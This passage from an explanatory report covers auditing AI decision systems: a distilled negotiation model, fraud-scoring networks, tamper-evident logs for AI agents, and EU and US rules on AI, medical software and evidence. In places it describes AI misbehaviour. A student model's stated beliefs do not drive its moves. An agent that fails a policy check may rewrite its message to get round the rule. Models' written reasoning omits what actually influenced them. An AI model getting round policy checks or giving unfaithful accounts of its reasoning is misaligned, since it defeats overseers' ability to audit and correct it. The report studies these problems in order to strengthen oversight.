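In *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, Cui and Lin (2026) tested a related design on conversations in which two campers divide packages of food, water and firewood. Each camper privately ranks the three goods, and each package is worth 5, 4 or 3 points depending on its rank. The system has to work out which of the six possible rankings the other camper has.

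Each ranking starts with a probability of one in six. At each turn, a language model scores how well the conversation fits each ranking. A separate program multiplies each ranking's previous probability by its score and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A planner then lists every possible division of the packages and, for each one, adds the system's points to the other camper's expected points. It uses these totals to decide whether to accept an offer or propose another. Cui and Lin call this system the teacher. They also trained a second language model of the same size, the student, to imitate the teacher by writing out the six probabilities and the next move.

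They tested both on 1,054 turns from 150 conversations and compared them with a much larger language model that simply followed detailed instructions. The Brier scores here average the squared error over the six rankings. The F1 score measures how well a system predicted when the human camper would accept an offer, and its maximum is 1.

| System | Brier score (lower is better) | F1 for accepting (higher is better) |
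|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities for all rankings | 0.139 | |
| Large language model with instructions | 0.194 | 0.947 |
| Teacher | 0.085 | 0.897 |
| Student | 0.114 | 0.908 |
| Student trained without probabilities | | 0.921 |

The explicit calculation improved the beliefs but made predictions of decisions slightly less accurate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the large model, because its probabilities came from counting votes in five runs and could only be multiples of 20%. The student's probabilities were also less reliable than its Brier score might suggest. Its average confidence was 72.5%, but the ranking it gave the highest probability was correct only 51.8% of the time.

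### A wrong belief or a wrong action?

The written probabilities let Cui and Lin look for the source of a bad move. For 181 decision turns, they checked whether the ranking the student gave the highest probability was correct, and whether the student's move matched what the planner would have chosen from the same probabilities.

| | Move matches the planner | Move differs from the planner |
|---|---|---|
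| Correct belief | 49 | 67 |
| Wrong belief | 27 | 38 |

In dialogue 533, the student correctly ranked the other camper's priorities as water, then firewood, then food, but it rejected a deal that both the human and the planner would have accepted. The error was therefore in its action. In dialogue 627, its bid suited its ranking, but the ranking was wrong, so the error was in its belief.

The student would have passed an ordinary test on Dialogue 33 because it accepted an offer, as the human did. But its stated belief confused the other camper's preferences for water and firewood, and the planner would have rejected the offer based on that belief.

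In the table, the student's move matched the planner's about 42% of the time whether its belief was right or wrong, which suggests that its beliefs had little effect on its moves. To test this, Cui and Lin replaced the student's probabilities with 100% for the correct ranking before it chose a move. Its move changed on only 1.5% of turns, and on 1.8% when they inserted a badly wrong ranking instead. The student had learned to write plausible probabilities and plausible moves without using the probabilities to choose the moves.

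An auditor should therefore repeat this experiment on any system that displays its beliefs. The teacher doesn't have this problem, because its planner calculates directly from the probabilities. If a decision needs an audit trail, keeping that separate calculation seems worth the small loss of predictive accuracy.

### The step that nobody has checked

Even in the teacher, the most important judgement remains hidden, because nobody can look up why the language model scores a remark about cold nights as a better fit for one ranking than another. Cui and Lin acknowledge that these scores are not calibrated likelihoods. When they had the model score only the newest remark at each turn, as applying Bayes' rule step by step requires, the results were worse than those from assigning equal probabilities at every setting they tried.

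The working version scores the whole conversation at every turn. If the program also carries forward the previous probabilities, as the published formula does, it counts early remarks more than once. In the fraud model, counting one warning sign twice would raise the probability from 15.4% to 76.6%.

It is easier to check whether the language model extracted a plain fact correctly, but a mistake can be just as serious. A claimant with a mismatched address has a 2.2% probability of fraud if she has recently moved and 47.6% if she has not. If the language model overlooks the sentence in which she mentions her move, the network will give the wrong probability even though its calculation is correct.

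Auditors can measure such errors by having people read a random sample of the same documents. Arunkumar V used a language model to list the reasons in each explanation and labelled 200 of the explanations by hand. The two sets of labels led to the same verdict in 95% of cases. Eight explanations passed only on the model's labels, and one passed only on the human's. An agency would want to know if errors mostly went in one direction, because errors that always count against the claimant don't average out.

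The network can then allow for the errors, as CHILD did for telephone reports from doctors. Suppose the language model records a mismatch in 98% of the files that contain one and 3% of those that don't. A recorded mismatch then appears in 88.5% of fraudulent claims and 7.75% of honest ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 11.4, and the probability of fraud from 15.4% to 10.3%. With two recorded signs, the probability falls from 76.6% to 56.8%. This assumes that the extraction errors are independent, which they may not be if one confusing letter causes both.

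### Records for systems that act in several steps

Some language models also act, by searching databases, sending messages or making payments. Such a system is called an agent. An agency's agent might search two registers, ask another program for a second opinion, write to the claimant and stop her payments. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set five conditions that the records of such a system have to meet. Applied to the benefit claim, they would require the following:

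| Condition | Auditor's question | What the agency should record |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Each register search, with the details entered and the answer returned |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Failed attempts, retries and approvals as well as the final action |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Every fact a rule depends on, such as whether an official approved the decision |
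| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the official who set the task to the program that stopped the payments |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Protection against later changes |

Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, fails a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way round the rule.

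Their third condition allows for three verdicts: the rule was followed, it was broken, or compliance cannot be checked. If an official must approve every decision to stop payments and the log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many other entries it contains.

For the last condition, they rank protection in four levels. The lowest has no protection, and at the second, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At the third, each entry contains a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. At the highest, digital signatures let outsiders verify the record themselves. In their tests, checking each action in advance and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so the delay is little reason to skip these steps. But a signature shows only that nobody has altered an entry since it was signed,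 and the entry may have been wrong from the start.

A list of actions also doesn't show why the system chose them. In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) proposes a "decision artifact" that records the policies in force, the options considered, the ones rejected and the reasons. In a test of his prototype, this record was enough to answer all six of his audit questions, while an ordinary log was enough to answer two. He chose the questions himself, and the reasons came from explicit rules, so the test doesn't show that a language model's own reasons would be as dependable.

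*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a model for the final decision that answers yes, no or "TBD". A "TBD" answer sends the case to a person or another fallback. The model's record includes the input's identifier, the model version, the probabilities of all three answers, the threshold and the final result. If the agency later raised its threshold from 50% to 80%, it could apply the new threshold to the stored probabilities and find every past claimant who would have been treated differently, without running the model again. This is useful if the supplier has withdrawn that version.

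Chandrasekaran, who works for the company Simple Machine Mind, reports that the model gave the right answer in 82.6% of 44,597 test cases. In a separate set, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points on average. With a replayable record, the agency can find the people affected by the remaining errors, but it still has to discover which decisions were wrong.

### When testing the results may be enough

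A developer could reply that most of this is unnecessary. Nobody asks an experienced doctor for a table of probabilities, and if a system's results are accurate and fair on a large sample, it may not matter how it produced them. Written reasoning can be wrong even when the decision is right, so running more tests might be a better use of time than reading it. Arcuschin and colleagues found influences that the models' reasoning rarely mentioned just by submitting files and counting decisions. The Michigan researchers also exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis model without its code or an explanation of any alert.

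This argument is strongest when a system makes similar decisions often, the right answer soon becomes known whatever the system decided, and mistakes are easy to reverse. Sorting letters by department is a good example. If a letter goes to the wrong office, someone notices and forwards it, and the agency can count the errors every week. The tests have to use the same model version and instructions as the live system, and files like the ones it receives.

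Stopping someone's payments meets few of these conditions. The agency learns the truth only about the claims it investigates. Small effects take many files to detect, and Arcuschin and colleagues used between 766 and 2,500 for each factor. A claimant also can't tell from a good average whether her own case is one of the errors. A reviewer could run her file repeatedly with and without the address mismatch and show that the mismatch changed the decision. But the claimant would still need the record of where the mismatch came from to prove that the register was wrong.

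## What does the law now require, and of whom?

The benefit claimant could use the EU's GDPR to ask for an explanation of her result, and SR 26-2 describes how US banks should check their own models. The EU's AI Act, American law on medical software, and a proposed rule of evidence for US federal courts affect whether anyone else can examine such a system.

| Rule | Systems covered | Who may inspect | What they may see | After a bad finding |
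|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties (from December 2027 or August 2028) | AI systems for listed uses, such as credit and public benefits, or in regulated products | National authorities | Documents and data, and source code as a last resort | Correction, withdrawal or a fine |
| US medical software that counts as a device | Software that fails any part of a four-part test | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | What the maker has to submit or keep on file | The FDA can keep the product off the market |
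| US medical software that passes the test | Software that leaves the judgement to a doctor | The doctor | A plain-language account of the inputs, method, data and test results | The doctor ignores the advice |
| Proposed Rule 707 (not in force) | Machine output offered in court without an expert | The judge | What the two sides present | The judge excludes the evidence from that case |

### Does the AI Act cover a scorecard?

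The AI Act became law in 2024, and its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. To count as high-risk, a program must first meet the Act's definition of an AI system. It must also either be part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or have a purpose listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's credit or deciding whether to grant, reduce or withdraw public benefits. Developers can claim an exemption for software that does only a minor preparatory task, but not if it profiles individuals, as a fraud score does. A fraud model that an agency uses to stop payments would therefore seem to meet the second condition.

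The first condition is harder to apply. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The system may adapt after it goes into use but doesn't have to, so a scorecard isn't excluded just because its points never change. The autonomy requirement is also easy to meet. According to the European Commission, a program meets it if a person enters the facts and the program produces a recommendation by itself.

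Most disputes will therefore concern the word "infers". The Commission's guidelines recognise two families of techniques that allow a system to infer. In machine learning, the system learns from data. In "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", experts encode rules, facts and relationships, and the software reasons from them. The guidelines also describe four kinds of software that fall outside the definition:

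- basic data processing, which follows fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling, such as a database filter or an ordinary spreadsheet
- systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, such as a program that allocates satellite bandwidth
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that evaluates positions by preset rules
- simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow

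A Bayesian network is probably an AI system, although the guidelines mention neither Bayesian networks nor scorecards. CHILD closely resembles the Commission's example of early medical expert systems, because a specialist supplied its numbers and the software infers the likely disease from a baby's signs. A network that learned its probabilities from past cases would instead qualify as machine learning. However, one passage refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from those that count as AI.

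A fixed rule set is probably not an AI system under the Act, whose introductory recitals exclude systems based on rules defined only by people to carry out operations automatically. Spain's BOSCO program, which applies legal rules to electricity discounts, would be hard to fit within the definition. MYCIN's rules also came from people, but it may qualify because it chained them together to reach its conclusions, and the Commission lists chaining and inference engines among the techniques of knowledge-based AI.

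This boundary excludes some of the software that has done the most harm, since the guidelines would treat Robodebt's income averaging much like a spreadsheet calculation. Still, a legislator can reasonably not want to regulate every spreadsheet as AI.

A scorecard could fall on either side. A lender could cite the passage on optimisation, which names logistic regression and suggests that long-established use is a sign that a system does only basic data processing. Scorecards have been used long enough to fit that description. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, rejects this reading. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* points out that, under the recitals, any one of learning, reasoning or modelling is enough to go beyond basic data processing. The guidelines contradict this by accepting that some models can infer but excluding them anyway.

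The ICCL's argument is the stronger one when a scorecard's points come from past loans. The Act lists credit assessment as high-risk, and excluding logistic regression would remove much of what that entry seems meant to cover. But if a manager had chosen the same points from experience, the scorecard would look like a fixed rule set. The guidelines are not binding, and only the European Court of Justice can settle the question.

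### What the developer and the user must record

For a high-risk system, the Act requires the developer to prepare technical documentation and keep it for ten years. The documentation, which the public cannot see, must explain the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the assumptions, where the data came from, and how the developer tested the system. In the fraud example, this should include the decision to treat the two warning signs as independent.

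The system must also be able to record events automatically throughout its life, and the organisation using it must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for a benefit claimant. Some Robodebt demands concerned income from several years earlier, and if an agency deleted its logs after seven months, a reviewer might be unable to establish which inputs and which version of the system had produced a result.

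The Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make a decision that significantly harms them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, this right also applies when a person made the final decision with the system's help. The right would let the claimant learn that a score of 76.6% led an official to stop her payments, but it does not entitle her to see the model's tables.

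For most uses on the list, including benefits and credit, developers assess their own compliance before putting a system on the market, without approval from an outside body. National market surveillance authorities can later examine the system, including its documentation and its training and testing data. They can also get the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and have found that testing and the other material are not enough. This is a sensible compromise between the two positions in the DNA cases, but an authority has to suspect that something is missing before it can ask for the code, and the documents for New York's FST gave no sign of the hidden function.

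An authority can order a company to correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The claimant can complain to the authority, but the Act does not require the agency to reopen decisions it made with a faulty system.

### Why Europe postponed these duties

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and delayed them. Under the new timetable, set out in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, stand-alone systems have until 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

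The main official reason for the delay is that the supporting standards aren't ready. These standards will tell developers how to meet duties that the Act states only in general terms. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the delay should give policymakers time to produce standards, tools and guidelines for businesses. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes the wider aim as simplifying the Act and reducing the regulatory burden.

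There is a good case for this, because a company that designed its logs and tests before the standards appeared might have to redo them, which a small lender could less easily afford than a large bank. But not every duty depends on a technical standard. The agency could start recording each claim's inputs, model version and threshold now, at very little cost.

The delay also allows more systems to qualify for an exemption. Under the 2024 Act, a system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its developer significantly changes its design. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that this cut-off has moved with the deadlines. A lender that introduces a scorecard in 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to meet the new duties. The exemption is more limited for public authorities, because the 2024 text gave them until August 2030 to make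 older systems comply.

National authorities gained their powers to enforce the Act on 2 August 2026, although Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can begin only once a country has set up its authority. The Omnibus also extends the legal basis for using personal data in certain checks for bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help auditors, who can't compare error rates between groups without knowing who belongs to each one. The Omnibus did not postpone the right to an explanation, but that right applies only to high-risk systems. Because the Omnibus did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the right will probably have little effect before December 2027.

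### When a doctor's review replaces the regulator's

American law has long treated some medical software as a medical device, which the FDA regulates. In December 2016, Congress exempted some programs that support clinical decisions. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, set out the four conditions for the exemption:

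1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

Under the fourth condition, software is exempt only if its user can check it. The reasoning is that a doctor who can see why a program recommends a drug can reject bad advice, so the regulator has less need to examine the program first. Software for patients and carers does not qualify.

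The FDA first read these conditions narrowly. Its September 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, treated a risk score for a particular disease as a specific output, not as support for a decision, so software that produced such a score failed the third condition. The agency was concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which it thought more likely when a program offers one answer instead of a list.

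Developers objected to the guidance. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* reported that the agency had significantly narrowed the exemption compared with its 2019 draft. Brad Thompson, a regulatory lawyer, argued that Congress had not mentioned time-critical decisions and that the FDA had added this restriction. BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reported his view that the guidance restricted both developers and the doctors who use their products.

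In January 2026, the agency replaced the guidance. It issued one version on 6 January and another on 29 January, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The main changes were:

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software that gives one answer, such as a risk score | Regulated as a device | Still technically a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
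| Urgent decisions | Fail the third and fourth conditions | Fail the fourth condition |
| What the doctor should learn about the method | A summary of the "logic or methods" | A summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic or methods |

The FDA gives examples of software it now intends not to regulate. One program predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, though the FDA would still regulate it if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. Another recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, which is close to what MYCIN did. CHILD would probably have been regulated, because doctors often have to act quickly when a newborn is blue from lack of oxygen.

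The agency still recommends telling doctors which inputs the software needs, what data the developers used, how the software performed in clinical studies, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's record. It says this applies even to complex or proprietary software. The information would help a doctor notice a wrong test result, or learn that the studies included few patients like hers.

"Statistical modelling based on 10,000 past patients" might be an acceptable summary of the general approach, but a doctor could not audit the model with it. She would not learn from it that the model treats two related symptoms as independent, and she could not discover poor calibration from one patient. Sepsis alerts like Epic's are not exempt, since Faruq and Deoras give software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a device. But a badly calibrated long-term risk score could now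 reach doctors without anyone at the FDA examining it.

The condition also concerns what the developer intends the software to allow, not what doctors do with it. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review a recommendation. It does not ask every developer to show that doctors actually review recommendations or catch mistakes.

FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the revision was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) reported in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency had not asked for public comment first, which they considered unusual for changes of this size. The change is easiest to defend for slow decisions with familiar inputs, where doctors have used printed risk tables for years. It is also easy to reverse, because the guidance is not binding and the law stays in place even when the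 agency chooses not to enforce it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical, so developers have to guess where the exemption ends.

### Should a machine's conclusion pass the test for an expert's?

Suppose a lender sues a borrower in a US federal court and offers a printout from its fraud software without calling an expert to explain it. The lender usually has to show only that the printout is relevant and authentic, according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026). If an expert gave the same opinion, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would require the lender to show that the opinion would help the court, was based on sufficient facts or data, came from reliable methods, and applied those methods reliably to the case.

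Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. It would apply to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness, if Rule 702 would govern the same evidence coming from a witness. A court could admit the evidence "only if it satisfies the requirements of Rule 702 (a)-(d)", which are the four requirements above. The published draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales.

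The rule would make little difference to DNA cases such as *Anderson*, because prosecutors normally present genotyping results through an expert, whose testimony Rule 702 already covers. It would not help most benefit claimants either, since their disputes usually begin in administrative hearings that don't follow the federal rules of evidence.

Federal judges' advisory committee on evidence published the proposal in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments. The main objections pulled in different directions:

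- The term is too vague. The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-oriented legal group, pointed out that any computer printout is literally machine-generated (Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also asked what counts as a machine).
- The rule covers too much. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, feared that courts would apply the stricter test to location data and security footage that they now admit routinely.
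- It covers too little, because it would apply only when a party admits that a machine produced the evidence, and so would not catch a disputed deepfake.
- It would cost too much. Parties might need technical experts to examine complex software, which would favour the richer side, and might use the hearings to cause delay.

National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports the last three of these. The US Department of Justice, which cast the only vote against publishing the proposal, argued that existing rules already deal with the problem. By contrast, Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported warnings from litigators that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value.

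The objection about cost is serious, but it leaves out the borrower's costs. Without the rule, the borrower may have to hire an expert to show that the lender's software is unreliable, although the lender chose the software and has better access to its records. The problem of scope may be easier to solve. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions". The rule would then cover a 76.6% probability of fraud but generally not a security video.

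In May 2026, the committee decided not to recommend the rule for the time being. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, told the committee's parent body that the committee had revised the draft and would keep working on it. Expert panels discussed the proposal in Boston on 15 October but struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). The European Commission has much the same difficulty with logistic regression. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

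Even if the rule passes, it will not give anyone a general right to inspect software. A judge could exclude a program's result if the supplier refused to disclose error rates or validation studies, and that might persuade some suppliers to disclose them. But a supplier that refused could still sell the program, and its customers could still use it in decisions that never reach a court.

### Are the rules getting stricter?

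On paper, European organisations will have more duties by the end of 2028 than in 2024, and Germany's new section on credit scoring takes effect in November 2026. In the US, recent federal changes have mostly loosened requirements. The FDA has relaxed its reading of the exemption, and bank supervisors have replaced their guidance with a version that sets no enforceable standards. The evidence rule has stalled.

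Some American states address audits directly. Illinois has an audit duty that dates from 2026, and California has a registry of auditors. Before relying on either, a claimant or borrower would have to check whether it covers systems that score individuals or only the developers of the largest AI models. A duty limited to the largest models would not cover the fraud network or a lender's scorecard, however many people they affected.

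Regulators and firms defend the delays and exemptions mainly on grounds of cost and proportionality, and this defence is stronger for some duties than for others. A full validation study or a court hearing with experts on both sides is expensive, so it makes sense to reserve these for decisions with serious consequences. But saving the inputs, version and result of each decision costs little for a scorecard or a small network. The AI Act would require much of this record-keeping for high-risk systems, but a fixed rule set like Robodebt's would probably remain exempt, even though its records would be the easiest to keep.
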